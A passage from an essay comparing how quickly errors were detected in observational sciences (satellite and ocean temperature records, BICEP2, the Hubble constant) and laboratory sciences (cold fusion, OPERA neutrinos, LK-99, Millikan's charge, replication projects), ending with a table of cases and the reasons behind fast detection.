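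4 × 0.008 − 3 × 0.052 = −0.12 °C a decade

Removing it changed the trend from −0.05 to +0.07 °C a decade. The error had been in print for six years.

Wentz and Schabel had become suspicious because, according to the same satellites, the lower layer was cooling by 0.17 °C a decade relative to the layer above it. Weather balloons showed no such difference. The false cooling was also concentrated in 1979–83 and 1989–92, when a more active sun heated the upper atmosphere and increased the drag on the satellites.

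Christy agreed that the effect was real, but Down To Earth's *Skeptics lose their main foothold in the global warming debate* reports that he had found three other factors that offset it, leaving a slight cooling of 0.01 °C a decade. One adjustment he and Spencer made was for the time of day. A satellite that first crosses the equator in the early afternoon may cross it towards evening some years later, when the air is cooler. They estimated the effect of this drift by comparing the views to the left and right of the satellite's path, because local time is slightly later on one side than on the other.

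In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz showed that this method could give badly wrong results if the satellite tilted even slightly. It would be reliable only if the tilt were less than a tenth of what the satellite's specifications allowed. They took the daily temperature cycle from a climate model instead and got a correction with the opposite sign in the tropics. Using a climate model here is a little awkward, because climatologists use the corrected data to test such models. However, Spencer and Christy accepted that they had made an error. When they replaced their correction with one based on satellites that passed at different hours, their warming trend also rose, from about 0.09 to 0.12 °C a decade. The error took a few years to find, though the exact time is hard to state because they had revised the daily correction several times.

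Before 1998, weather balloons had shown about the same cooling as the satellites, so they had not settled the matter. *Radiosonde Daytime Biases and Late-20th Century Warming*, also published in 2005, helps explain this agreement. Sunlight heats a balloon's thermometer. Manufacturers had gradually reduced this effect, so daytime readings fell over the years relative to night-time ones even where the air had not cooled. The satellites and balloons may have agreed partly because both had errors in the same direction.

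### An ocean that seemed to lose heat

The oceans absorb most of the extra heat from global warming. In September 2006, Lyman, Willis and Johnson reported in *Recent cooling of the upper ocean* that the top 750 metres had lost 3.2 × 10²² joules between 2003 and 2005, about a fifth of the heat the upper ocean had gained since 1955.

This result was hard to reconcile with two budgets, in which separately measured quantities should add up. The first was the Earth's energy budget. The reported heat loss amounted to 1 W/m² over the whole planet, but satellites that compared incoming sunlight with outgoing energy showed the Earth still gaining heat. The heat lost from the ocean would have had to be stored elsewhere on Earth, and nothing else on the planet could store that much.

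The other budget was for sea level, which rises when water expands or when melting ice adds more of it. By the conversion that Lyman and colleagues used, the cooling should have lowered the sea by about

3.2 × 10²² ÷ 5.1 × 10²² = 0.63 cm

or 6 millimetres. Satellites showed it rising by about 3 millimetres a year. Water from land would therefore have had to add some 12 millimetres in two years. At first Josh Willis, one of the three researchers, thought that a burst of melting might explain this. But a pair of satellites called GRACE, which detect shifts of mass through changes in gravity, found too little melting.

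A budget that does not balance shows that at least one entry is wrong, but not which one. NASA's *Correcting Ocean Cooling* describes how Willis spent months looking for a fault in the ocean data. In February 2007 he added the newest readings and saw that almost the whole Atlantic had turned implausibly cold. He compared the instruments with one another and with satellite measurements of sea level, and found two faults.

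The first fault was in the Argo floats, robots that sink, drift and measure the water as they rise. A processing error in some of the floats matched temperatures with the wrong pressures, and so with the wrong depths. Willis, Lyman and colleagues estimate in *In Situ Data Biases and Recent Ocean Heat Content Variability* that the error affected about 8% of all float profiles and made their readings more than 0.5 °C too cold at depths of 400 to 700 metres. The second fault was in expendable probes that ships drop overboard. These do not measure depth, so oceanographers calculate it from how fast a probe should fall. The calculated depths were about 2% too great, which made the ocean look too warm. As floats replaced probes, the average moved from readings that were too warm towards ones that were accurate or too cold.

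| Data used | Change in upper-ocean heat, 2003–2006 (10²¹ joules) |
|---|---|
| All instruments | −77 |
| All except the faulty floats | −41 |
| Sound floats only | −4 ± 18 |

Lyman and colleagues had considered whether the new floats had caused the cooling in their results. They repeated the calculation without any floats and still found some cooling, although it was weaker and more uncertain. The floats alone also showed cooling. They missed a constant gap of about 75 × 10²¹ joules between the heat estimated from probes and from floats, because they had subtracted each curve's own average before plotting it.

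The error was found about five months after publication. In August 2007, the team published *Correction to "Recent cooling of the upper ocean"*, in which they wrote that they had carefully estimated the effect of sparse sampling but had not looked for biases between types of instrument.

The probe error had also distorted older results. A history of ocean heat published in 2000 showed a large rise in the late 1970s and a fall around 1980, which climate models did not reproduce. Lyman and colleagues had treated such swings as real and considered their absence a shortcoming of the models. When oceanographers corrected the probe data in 2008, the swings became much smaller. The estimated contribution of warming water to sea level rise since 1961 went up by half, which largely balanced the sea level budget up to the late 1990s.

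### Buckets of seawater

Before the Second World War, sailors took most sea temperature measurements by hauling up a bucket of water and putting a thermometer in it. The water cooled by evaporation while it stood on deck. Chan and colleagues (2019) note that a canvas bucket left there for three minutes can give a reading about 0.5 °C colder than a wooden one. Few ships recorded when they switched from wood to canvas, so climatologists had to guess how much to correct the readings.

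*Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations* (Sippel, Kent and colleagues, 2024) checked these corrections by comparing ocean temperatures with land temperatures. The two records shouldn't match exactly, because land warms faster and both records have gaps. Sippel and colleagues therefore used simulated climates, where the temperature is known everywhere, to work out how to estimate the global average from the places measured each month. They did this separately for land stations and for ships.

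The two estimates agree closely on the warming since the late nineteenth century, at 1.06 and 1.10 °C. But from 1900 to 1930 the estimate from ships is about 0.26 °C colder than the one from land, a gap well outside the range that natural variability produced in 602 simulations.

The land record might have been the faulty one, or all the models might have lacked some process that can separate land and ocean temperatures for decades. Sippel and colleagues therefore looked at corals, tree rings and other natural records of past temperature. These agreed with the land stations, showing little global change between the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The researchers also found a likely cause for at least part of the gap. American ships supplied some of the coldest readings, and their observers had instructions to keep the thermometer in the bucket on deck for at least three minutes.

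Chan, Gebbie and Huybers (2025) later found evidence in the ship measurements themselves. The type of bucket affects how much the recorded temperature changes between day and night. They concluded from the size of that daily cycle that ships had mostly switched to canvas buckets by the early 1900s, two decades earlier than climatologists had commonly assumed.

The usual bucket correction dates from 1995. In 2018, Kevin Cowtan and colleagues compared measurements from ships with those from coastal weather stations and reported a cold bias, which had therefore gone undetected for at least 23 years. Chan, Gebbie and Huybers found it again in 2023 with a more physical method, in *Global and Regional Discrepancies between Early-Twentieth-Century Coastal Air and Sea Surface Temperature*. Correcting this bias hardly changes total warming since the nineteenth century, but it reduces the rapid warming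 between about 1910 and 1940 and brings it closer to what models simulate.

Chan, Kent and colleagues report in *Choosing the Right Sea Surface Temperature Dataset* that by April 2026 only two data sets included a specific adjustment for the cold bias. Researchers are generally slow to switch data sets, partly because they know the old ones and switching takes work. A data set released in 2003 was still among the most cited in 2025, although it leaves out a correction for ships after 1950 and so shows too little warming since 2000.

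### Dust in front of the microwave background

Researchers can misinterpret what an instrument detects even when it works properly. On 17 March 2014, the BICEP2 telescope team at the South Pole announced it had found the twist in the polarisation of the microwave background that gravitational waves from inflation should produce. The team put r, the relative strength of those waves, at about 0.2.

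Dust in our galaxy also gives off polarised microwaves, and these can have the same twist. Cosmologists can tell the two apart by observing at several frequencies, because dust is much brighter at high frequencies. BICEP2 had observed at only one, 150 gigahertz, so the team had to estimate the dust from models, one of which used a map taken from a conference slide. They concluded that there was too little dust to explain the signal.

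Within about two months, other cosmologists questioned BICEP2's reported detection of gravitational waves. *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes including dust polarization* (2014), by Michael Mortonson and Uroš Seljak, found that dust alone could account for the signal. Raphael Flauger, Colin Hill and David Spergel made four separate estimates of the dust and concluded that BICEP2's data could not distinguish dust from gravitational waves.

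These papers showed that the claim was unsafe, but nobody had yet published a good measurement of the dust in that part of the sky. The Planck satellite had observed the region at 353 gigahertz. On the scale cosmologists use, polarised dust is roughly 25 times as strong at that frequency as at 150 gigahertz, while gravitational waves would look equally strong at both. Planck's scientists released their results in September 2014. *Constraint on the primordial gravitational waves from the joint analysis of BICEP2* (2014) explains that the expected signal from dust was about as large as the whole signal BICEP2 had detected.

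The two teams then combined their data. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (2015), released less than 11 months after the announcement, found strong evidence of dust and no significant evidence of gravitational waves. The South Pole team later also observed at 95 and 220 gigahertz, and its paper *BICEP2 / Keck Array x* (2018) attributes most or all of the original signal to dust.

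Repeating the observation would not have caught this mistake. The team's next telescope, the Keck Array, recorded the same pattern at 150 gigahertz, because the polarisation was real. The team needed a measurement that could distinguish dust from gravitational waves. Planck had already collected the data, which is a large part of why the mistake was found so quickly.

### A universe younger than the Earth

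Edwin Hubble's first measurement of the expansion rate had a much longer-lived error. In 1929 he put it at about 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec, roughly seven times either of today's two competing values. If the universe had always expanded at Hubble's rate, its age would be about

978 ÷ 500 = 2 billion years

where 978 converts the units. By the 1940s, geologists had used radioactive decay to show that the Earth was older than that. The contradiction was one motive for the steady-state theory, in which the universe has no beginning. Few people guessed that the distances were so wrong.

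Hubble had based his distances to galaxies on Cepheids, pulsating stars whose period indicates their true brightness. Walter Baade found the first large error in these distances by looking for fainter pulsating stars, called RR Lyrae stars, in the Andromeda galaxy. At the accepted distance, the new 200-inch telescope on Palomar Mountain should just have been able to photograph them. Baade saw only the brightest stars of the same old population, so he concluded that Andromeda must be further away.

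In 1952 he explained that there are two kinds of Cepheid, and that the kind Hubble had seen in Andromeda is about four times as bright as the kind astronomers had used to set the scale. A star four times as bright must be twice as far away to look the same from Earth, so Baade's correction doubled the distances to other galaxies and halved the expansion rate to about 250. In 1958 Allan Sandage showed that some of the "brightest stars" Hubble had used in more distant galaxies were glowing clouds of gas, and lowered the rate to about 75.

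Baade's correction took 23 years and Sandage's 29. Better telescopes helped, but there had been clues besides the age of the Earth. The star clusters around Andromeda seemed much fainter than those around our galaxy, and our galaxy seemed to be larger than almost any other.

### Why agreement can mislead

Hubble's several methods of measuring distance agreed with one another. He used Cepheids to calibrate the brightest stars, and the brightest stars to calibrate whole galaxies. An error in the Cepheid calibration therefore made all the distances too small by the same factor, and comparing the methods could not reveal it.

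Suppose that four groups measure the same temperature. Each makes its own error of about 0.1 °C, but all four also rely on a calibration that is wrong by 0.2 °C. Their results will differ only because of their separate errors, so an investigator who averages them may think that the average is accurate to

0.1 ÷ √4 = 0.05 °C

The average is really likely to be wrong by about

√(0.2² + 0.05²) = 0.21 °C

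A hundred groups would reduce this only to about 0.20 °C, but would make it look like 0.01 °C.

The standard data sets of sea surface temperature in the early twentieth century all draw on one archive of ship measurements. Their corrections for the years before the Second World War also relied on similar assumptions about how the buckets used to collect seawater had changed. Their agreement was reassuring, but it was not independent evidence that the corrections were right.

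Correcting an error can also make one record depend on another. Both data sets that now adjust for the cold bias do so partly by bringing ocean temperatures into line with those on land. This probably makes them more accurate, but they can no longer be properly tested by comparing land and ocean. Sandford and Rayner (2026), in *Addressing the World War 2 Warm Anomaly in HadSST.4.2.0.0*, make this point and try to avoid the problem.

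Sea temperature records showed a false warm spell from 1941 to 1945. During the war, many ships stopped measuring the temperature of seawater collected in buckets and instead measured the water entering the engine room, which was usually a little warmer than the sea. Sandford and Rayner assumed that engine rooms had added at least 0.2 °C to the readings, whereas the previous version of their record had allowed for anything from zero to 0.5 °C. This change cut the warm spell from 0.21 to 0.11 °C without using any land temperatures.

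The new figure is close to the middle of the range other researchers had estimated, but this does not confirm the figure, because Sandford and Rayner had used that range to choose their lower limit. A dip in 1942 and 1943 is better evidence. It is absent from the previous version of the ocean record but appears in the corrected version and in land records, which they had not used to correct the ocean record.

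Satellite measurements of the Earth's energy budget now have a similar limitation. The satellites measure changes well but can't measure the small difference between incoming and outgoing energy accurately enough, so scientists adjust its long-term average to match the ocean warming measured by the floats. Scientists can still use the satellite data to detect a sudden false cooling like the one reported in 2006, but not to check whether the floats' long-term average is right.

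### Hiding the answer

Researchers are more likely to find an error if it gives a surprising result, so a mistake that agrees with an earlier error is more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose that the accepted value of some quantity is 5% too low, and that a new analysis is equally likely to contain a mistake that lowers its result by 5% or raises it by 5%. If the mistake lowers the result, it matches the accepted value and the team publishes it. If the mistake raises the result to about 10% above the accepted value, the team searches until it finds out why.

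In the climate cases, the corrections to satellites, floats and buckets all brought observations closer to the models. Each had a physical explanation that others could check, but it is fair to worry that climatologists looked less hard for errors that would widen the gap. However, Sippel and colleagues show that the standard corrections raise recorded ocean temperatures between 1900 and 1940 by about 0.34 °C, which reduces the estimated long-term warming.

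In a blind analysis, researchers hide the result from themselves until they have fixed the method, so they cannot stop checking for errors when they get an answer they like. They may add a secret number to every measurement, or develop the analysis without looking at the part of the data where a signal would appear. The DESI galaxy survey team altered the recorded redshifts so that the catalogue resembled one from a universe with different properties. They tested and finalized the analysis on the altered catalogue, then ran it on the real one.

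Blind analysis might not have prevented BICEP2's error, because the team could have hidden the strength of the signal and still underestimated the dust. It is also difficult to apply to a temperature record that researchers have already seen.

Climatologists can instead test their methods for removing errors on invented data. In a test published in 2012, Victor Venema and colleagues created artificial weather station records and planted errors in them, such as the sudden jump that occurs when someone moves a thermometer. Other researchers tried to remove the errors without knowing where they were. Most of the methods improved the temperature records, but only the best improved the rainfall records. Such a test measures how well a method removes the kinds of error that the test's designers thought to include.

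### LIGO's false signal

Physicists at LIGO had a similar problem before 2015, because they had never seen a real gravitational wave and needed to know whether they would recognise one. A few of them therefore had permission to plant false signals, by moving the detectors' mirrors very slightly, without telling the others.

On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded a planted signal that resembled two dense bodies spiralling together. Hundreds of physicists, who did not know it was planted, spent about six months analysing it. They estimated that noise would imitate such a signal less than once in 7,000 years, and prepared a paper announcing the discovery. They learned that the signal was planted when they gathered to open a sealed envelope in March 2011.

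The exercise tested the whole process, from the instruments and software to the arguments over whether the evidence was good enough. An earlier test, in 2007, had been less successful because the physicists noticed the planted signal but could not agree that it was strong enough to claim as a detection. Planted signals also gave them a reason to be careful, since a discovery announced too early might turn out to be a test.

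A planted signal cannot show whether real sources produce the waves that theorists expect, because it is made using the theorists' own calculations. It also does not protect against a natural disturbance that nobody has thought to imitate. When a strong signal arrived on 14 September 2015, the physicists had to check that nobody had planted it before they could start to believe it was real.

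## Are errors caught faster in laboratory sciences?

The errors in old temperature records and galaxy distances lasted from a few months to almost 30 years, and nobody could repeat the original measurements. Chemists and physicists can usually repeat theirs. If the ability to repeat measurements determines how quickly errors are caught, they should find their mistakes much sooner, and three famous cases suggest that they do.

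### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had made atomic nuclei fuse at room temperature. Fusion powers the stars, and physicists had spent perhaps $10 billion trying to harness it with extremely hot machines. According to Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask* (1989), Pons and Fleischmann used equipment simple enough for a first-year chemistry course. It was a glass jar of heavy water (which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen) with palladium and platinum electrodes. They said it gave out four times as much power as they put in.

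Almost any chemistry department could try the cold fusion experiment. Some researchers worked out the size of the jar from newspaper photographs. At Caltech, a couple of postdocs started the work for fun, and it soon took over a nuclear astrophysics laboratory, according to Engineering & Science's *Quest for Fusion* (1989). Within two months scores of groups were involved, and Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* (1989) reported that negative results outnumbered positive ones. The rush also produced new errors. Physics World describes laboratories that announced confirmations before running adequate controls and then had to retract their claims.

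Failed repetitions did not settle the matter, because supporters said that the effect came and went for unknown reasons. The missing neutrons were harder to explain. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules on average, so one watt of heat requires

1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) = 1.7 × 10¹² fusions a second

About half of these reactions should produce a neutron. That is nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stood beside the jar for an hour. Some experimenters did report neutrons, but only about a trillionth of the number needed to account for the heat. Pons and Fleischmann replied that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process. This changed an auxiliary assumption, but they made no new prediction that others could test.

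A US government panel had already called the evidence unpersuasive in a draft that July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research*, and its final report was approved on 2 November. The panel added, at the physicist Norman Ramsey's urging, that it could not categorically disprove every claim, because even supporters could not repeat the effect reliably. Axios' *The University of Utah claimed it achieved cold fusion 35 years ago* (2024) says that the university put $4.5 million into a cold fusion institute that August. The institute stayed open until June 1991, more than a year after the panel's final report.

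### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, a detector under a mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN, 730 kilometres away, were arriving about 58 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. That difference was more than five times the estimated error.

Nobody could repeat this on a laboratory bench. OPERA's own physicists repeated it that autumn with much shorter pulses of neutrinos but the same faulty clock signal, and CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) records that the result did not change.

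In December the OPERA team checked the optical fibre that carried the time from a GPS receiver down to the detector. The signal was arriving 73 nanoseconds later than it had in 2006 and 2007, and by February they had traced the delay to a badly connected cable. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) also describes a clock that ran slightly fast, which had hidden part of the false effect. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with an error of about 11 nanoseconds.

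The physicists then used old records to find when the cable had come loose. Particles from cosmic rays sometimes pass through OPERA and then through another detector 160 metres away. The recorded time between the two detections had jumped in August 2008 and returned to normal in December 2011. The fault had gone unnoticed in a laboratory for more than three years before a strange result led the physicists to check the cable.

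Other detectors at the same site helped to settle the question. ICARUS, which had its own timing system, detected seven neutrinos from the same beam, and in March 2012 its team reported that the neutrinos had travelled no faster than light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) notes that if OPERA had been right, physicists would have had to rethink their subject's basic principles. By June, four experiments had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

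Astronomers had found some contrary evidence decades earlier. If neutrinos from the supernova of 1987 had exceeded the speed of light by the same fraction, they would have reached the Earth about four years before the light, but they arrived only hours before it. But the supernova's neutrinos had far less energy than CERN's, so this did not rule out OPERA's result.

### The impurity in LK-99

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but all the confirmed ones need extreme cold or very high pressure. In late July 2023 a team in Seoul claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at normal pressure and temperatures up to 127 °C. Their evidence was a sharp drop in resistance and a video of a sample half floating above a magnet.

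The ingredients of LK-99 were ordinary, and dozens of groups tried the recipe. *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* (2023), posted the same month, describes a sample that did not levitate a magnet. The result was not conclusive, because another batch might have been better.

On 7 August, according to Garisto (2023), researchers at Peking University explained the floating. Their own samples also floated because they were slightly magnetic, like iron filings. The chemist Prashant Jain recognised the temperature at which the resistance had dropped, 104.8 °C, because copper sulfide changes structure at almost exactly that temperature. The recipe leaves large amounts of copper and sulfur behind. A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences then compared samples containing 5% and 70% copper sulfide, and only the 70% sample showed the drop in resistance.

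On 14 August a German group reported in *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (Puphal, Akbar and colleagues, 2023) that pure crystals of LK-99 were transparent and barely conducted electricity. The claim had lasted about three weeks. It clearly helped that researchers could add or remove the suspected impurity. Simply repeating the experiment could have misled them, though. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) followed the published recipe closely and found the same strange behaviour, which it also traced to copper sulfide.

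### The charge of the electron

Other laboratory errors have lasted much longer. In 1913 Robert Millikan published a value for the electron's charge that was about 0.6% too small. He had watched tiny charged drops of oil between two metal plates. With no voltage on the plates, a drop falls at a steady speed that depends on its radius and on the air's viscosity, or resistance to motion through it. Millikan used the speed and the viscosity to calculate the radius, then worked out the charge from the voltage needed to lift the drop.

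For a given falling speed, the calculated radius is proportional to the square root of the viscosity, and the drag on the drop is proportional to the viscosity times the radius. The charge therefore depends on

viscosity × √viscosity = viscosity^(3/2)

Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air was about 0.4% too low, which made his value for the electron's charge about 0.6% too low. Anyone who repeated the experiment with the same viscosity figure would have got the same wrong charge, however many drops they measured.

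Other physicists used this value of the electron's charge to calculate the spacing of atoms in crystals, then used the crystals to measure X-ray wavelengths. Allchin (2024), in *Three nobel prizes later*, describes how the mistake in the viscosity of air passed through the work of three Nobel laureates over 15 years. In 1928 a Swedish graduate student, Erik Bäcklin, measured X-rays with a finely ruled grating instead of a crystal and got slightly longer wavelengths. New measurements in the 1930s confirmed that the viscosity figure was the cause. As with the early Hubble constant, scientists found the error only when someone used a method that did not depend on the faulty number.

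Chemists took 45 years to correct a far larger error. Von Hippel's *When Does Science Self-Correct?* describes how Fritz Haber planned to pay Germany's war reparations with gold from seawater, relying on an 1878 estimate of 65 micrograms per litre. His backers built him a laboratory on an ocean liner. In 1923 he found that the sea contained less than a ten-thousandth of the gold he had expected.

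### Bacteria that seemed to live on arsenic

In December 2010 Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reported in *Science* that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could build its DNA with arsenic in place of phosphorus, which all known life needs. They had grown it in a liquid with plenty of arsenic and no added phosphorus.

Critics objected within days that the liquid the bacterium grew in was contaminated with traces of phosphorus, and that the DNA might not have been clean. The biologist Rosemary Redfield obtained the bacterium and tried to repeat the work. In July 2012 *Science* published her group's finding that carefully purified DNA had no detectable arsenic built into it. Another group showed that the bacterium could not grow without phosphorus. The error took 19 months to detect, although growing the cells and cleaning the DNA takes only weeks.

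*Science* did not retract the paper until July 2025. Its editors did not allege misconduct, and the original team objected to the retraction. The 13-year delay is a poor measure of how quickly biologists accepted the correction, because most had stopped believing the claim long before.

### Two lifetimes for the neutron

A free neutron decays after about 15 minutes on average. Physicists can trap very cold neutrons in a "bottle" and later count how many are left, or they can count the protons produced by neutrons decaying in a beam. The bottle method gives an average lifetime of 878.4 ± 0.5 seconds, and the beam method gives 888.0 ± 2.0 seconds. The gap is 4.6 times the combined error, and physicists have known about it for about 20 years.

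A beam experiment that missed about 1% of the protons would produce such a gap. In *Detection of Molecular Hydrogen in a Proton Trap*, Caylor, Biswas and colleagues (2025) tested one way protons could be missed. A trapped proton can take an electron from a stray hydrogen molecule and escape as a hydrogen atom. They showed that this occurs in their equipment, but it is unlikely to have significantly affected the American beam result. The American experiment's design was very similar to that of an earlier one in France, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

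Fuwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2024), in *Improved measurements of neutron lifetime with cold neutron beam at J-PARC*, used a beam but counted electrons instead of protons. They got 877.2 seconds, with an error of about 4 seconds, which agrees with the bottle experiments. They analyzed the data blind, but their results under four sets of conditions ranged from 870.9 to 884.8 seconds. That is more disagreement than chance would normally allow, and they don't know why.

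Cosmologists can use observations to provide another check on this laboratory measurement. In the first minutes of the universe, neutrons decayed until the remaining ones were bound into helium, so a longer neutron lifetime would have left more helium. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) infers a lifetime of 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds from the amount of helium, which again favours the bottle experiments.

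Theorists have suggested that about 1% of neutrons decay into particles that the beam experiments cannot detect, or that newly released neutrons are in an excited state. Silagadze (2026) reviews these ideas in *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays* and finds none of them convincing.

The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, is a similar case to the neutron. Physicists spent 25 years on a mismatch between theory and experiment for the muon. According to Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026), new calculations seem to have removed the mismatch but conflict with other experiments.

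### Experiments that do not repeat

All these cases became famous. Replication projects give a better idea of ordinary experiments, because their organisers choose many published results by a rule and try to reproduce them.

| Project | What researchers repeated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies from leading journals of 2008 | 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant effect, against 97% of the originals |
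| Cancer biology, 2021 | 50 experiments from 23 papers | the typical effect was 85% smaller |
| Brazilian biomedicine, 2025 | 47 experiments | 15% to 45% held up, depending on the criterion |
| Social and behavioural sciences (SCORE), 2026 | 164 papers | about half held up |

Some of the SCORE studies used surveys or existing data, but the other projects consisted mostly of controlled experiments. A failed repeat does not prove the original wrong, since the repeat may be at fault. Even so, these rates are much too low for bad luck in the repeats to explain most of the failures.

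Experimental control protects against confounders, but not against selective publication. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their experiments detect half of the true effects and give false positives for 5% of the rest. They will get 50 correct positive results and 45 false ones. If they publish only the positive results, almost half of what they publish will be wrong, even though they carried out every experiment properly.

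Repeating an experiment is also harder than it sounds. The cancer project's organisers had planned to repeat 193 experiments, but none of the original papers described its methods fully enough for them to do so without asking for more information. Many of the original researchers did not help.

The number of subjects is another obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, an experimenter needs roughly

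16 ÷ (size of effect)²

people in each group, where the size is in standard deviations. An effect of 0.8 needs about 25 people per group, and one of 0.2 needs 400. Repetition is cheap mainly when the effect is large.

Psychologists have also made little use of replication results. Von Hippel reports that in 2022, seven years after the first project, researchers were citing findings that had failed to replicate as often as those that had replicated, and rarely mentioned the failure.

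### The cases side by side

The table compares the laboratory cases with observational ones. The waiting time is a rough estimate of how long people would have had to wait for suitable evidence if they had started looking at once.

| Claim | Year | Error found | Waiting time | Detection time | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Laboratory* | | | | | |
| Cold fusion† | 1989 | 1989 | weeks | 2–7 months | failed repeats, missing neutrons |
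| Neutrinos faster than light | 2011 | 2012 | weeks | 5 months | check of a cable, then other detectors |
| LK-99 | 2023 | 2023 | days | 3 weeks | copper sulfide, pure crystals |
| Arsenic in DNA | 2010 | 2012 | weeks | 19 months | cleaner DNA |
| Psychology findings† | 2008 | 2015 | months | up to 7 years | organised repeats |
| Electron's charge | 1913 | 1928 | months | 15 years | X-ray wavelengths |
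| Gold in seawater | 1878 | 1923 | weeks | 45 years | an attempt to extract it |
| Neutron lifetime from beams | 2003 | unresolved | years | 23 years so far, if wrong | conflict with bottles |
| *Observational* | | | | | |
| Cooling ocean | 2006 | 2007 | none | 5 months | sea level, comparison of instruments |
| Gravitational waves (BICEP2) | 2014 | 2014–15 | none | 2–11 months | measurements of dust |
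| Satellite temperatures | 1992 | 1998 | none | 6 years | sinking orbits |
| Vitamin E and heart disease | 1993 | 2000 | about 5 years | 7 years | randomised trial |
| Hormones and heart disease | 1991 | 2002 | about 5 years | 11 years | randomised trial |
| Half-day error in a star survey | 2004 | 2018 | none | 14 years | a forecast that relied on it |
| Hubble constant | 1929 | 1952 | about 20 years | 23 years | fainter stars in Andromeda |
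| Bucket corrections | 1995 | 2018 | none | 23 years | coastal weather stations |

† Uptake took at least as long as detection. For cold fusion this applies only to a minority of researchers.

Errors took a median of about four years to detect in the laboratory cases and nine in the observational ones. This difference means little, because leaving out cold fusion and LK-99 would raise the laboratory median to 11 years and reverse the order.

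### What the fast cases have in common

Being able to manipulate the object of study does not distinguish the errors caught quickly from those caught slowly. Oceanographers and cosmologists corrected two errors within a year without manipulating the ocean or the sky, while physicists and chemists who could repeat their measurements at will missed errors for decades. Manipulation did make it easier to identify the cause of LK-99's behaviour. These cases fit Boyd and Matthiessen's view that a clear signal and a well-understood background matter more than manipulation.

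The length of a test cycle sets a minimum time for detecting an error. Nobody could have refuted the claims about vitamin E or hormones in three weeks, because heart disease takes years to develop. But in many rows, detection took far longer than the wait for evidence because nobody looked. A chemist could have checked the gold in seawater within weeks, and the data that exposed the half-day error in the star survey had been available for years.

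Having many groups test the claims helped with cold fusion and LK-99, but the neutrino case involved only four detectors, and the team that reported the cooling ocean found its own mistake. The groups' independence seems to matter more than their number. Sensible Medicine's *Errors in Science* distinguishes random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, from mistakes that other researchers copy. Its example is the belief that gardening prevents obesity, which spread through reviews citing studies that had not found the effect or had not measured it.

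Being large makes an error easier to find, but does not prompt anyone to look for it. The estimate of gold was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000 and lasted three times as long as Millikan's error of 0.6%. Hubble's expansion rate, also far too high, outlasted Millikan's error as well.

Errors are easier to spot when a theory makes precise predictions. Physicists knew how many neutrons a watt of fusion should produce and how fast light travels, and oceanographers knew roughly how much the sea should shrink if it cooled. In most of psychology, no theory predicts whether an effect should be 0.2 or 0.8 standard deviations, so a false result looks much like a true one. Von Hippel argues that if a chemist specifies the temperature, pressure and catalyst and someone else gets a different result, one of them has made a mistake, whereas a social scientist can blame some unknown difference in circumstances.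 Cold fusion's supporters also blamed unknown differences, but nuclear physicists could point to the missing neutrons.

The table best fits the explanation that errors are caught faster when people have more incentive to check. Every error found within a year concerned a result that would have changed physics, could have made a fortune or contradicted other important measurements. Von Hippel emphasises practical use as an incentive. In 1900 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald offered the company BASF a process for making ammonia from the air, for a million marks. BASF could not sell fertiliser made this way unless the process worked, so it had a junior chemist, Carl Bosch, check it. He found that the nitrogen was coming from impurities in the iron catalyst rather than the air.

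Practical value gives companies a reason to check a finding, but the check corrects the public record only if someone also has a reason to publish it. Cancer biology has enormous commercial value, and the drug company Amgen checked 53 landmark studies, most of them on cancer. In 2012 its former head of cancer research reported that the company had confirmed only six, but he did not say which ones had failed. Amgen could avoid wasting money on the failed studies, while other researchers went on reading them without knowing which they were.

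Laboratory scientists probably catch errors faster when people already want to test a claim, because they can often get an answer within weeks. A short test cycle makes little difference for a claim that nobody doubts. This is a judgement from 16 cases, and some of the explanations are hard to separate, since a result that contradicts a precise theory also gives people a strong incentive to check it.

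### Errors that are missing from the table

The cases in the table are not a fair sample of errors. People remember cold fusion and LK-99 partly because they were refuted quickly and publicly. Errors that nobody has found cannot appear in the table, and there may be more of them in one kind of science than in the other. If laboratory scientists found all their errors within 20 years and astronomers never found half of theirs, the two could still look alike in a table of known errors.

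The recent cases are also biased towards errors that were found quickly. An error published in 2023 can be in the table only if someone found it within about three years, while one from 1913 could have taken a century to find and still be included.

The same problem affects figures for retractions, which are the nearest thing to a general measurement. In 2013 Grant Steen and colleagues found that retracted biomedical papers had taken an average of 33 months to be retracted. The average was about 50 months for papers published by 2002 and 24 months for later ones, but the later figure left out papers that would be retracted after the study. Retraction dates are also a poor guide to when errors are detected. Biologists refuted the arsenic claim in 19 months, but the retraction took more than 14 years. Journals do not usually retract honest measurements that turn out to be slightly wrong, so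 retraction figures would not have included Millikan's error.

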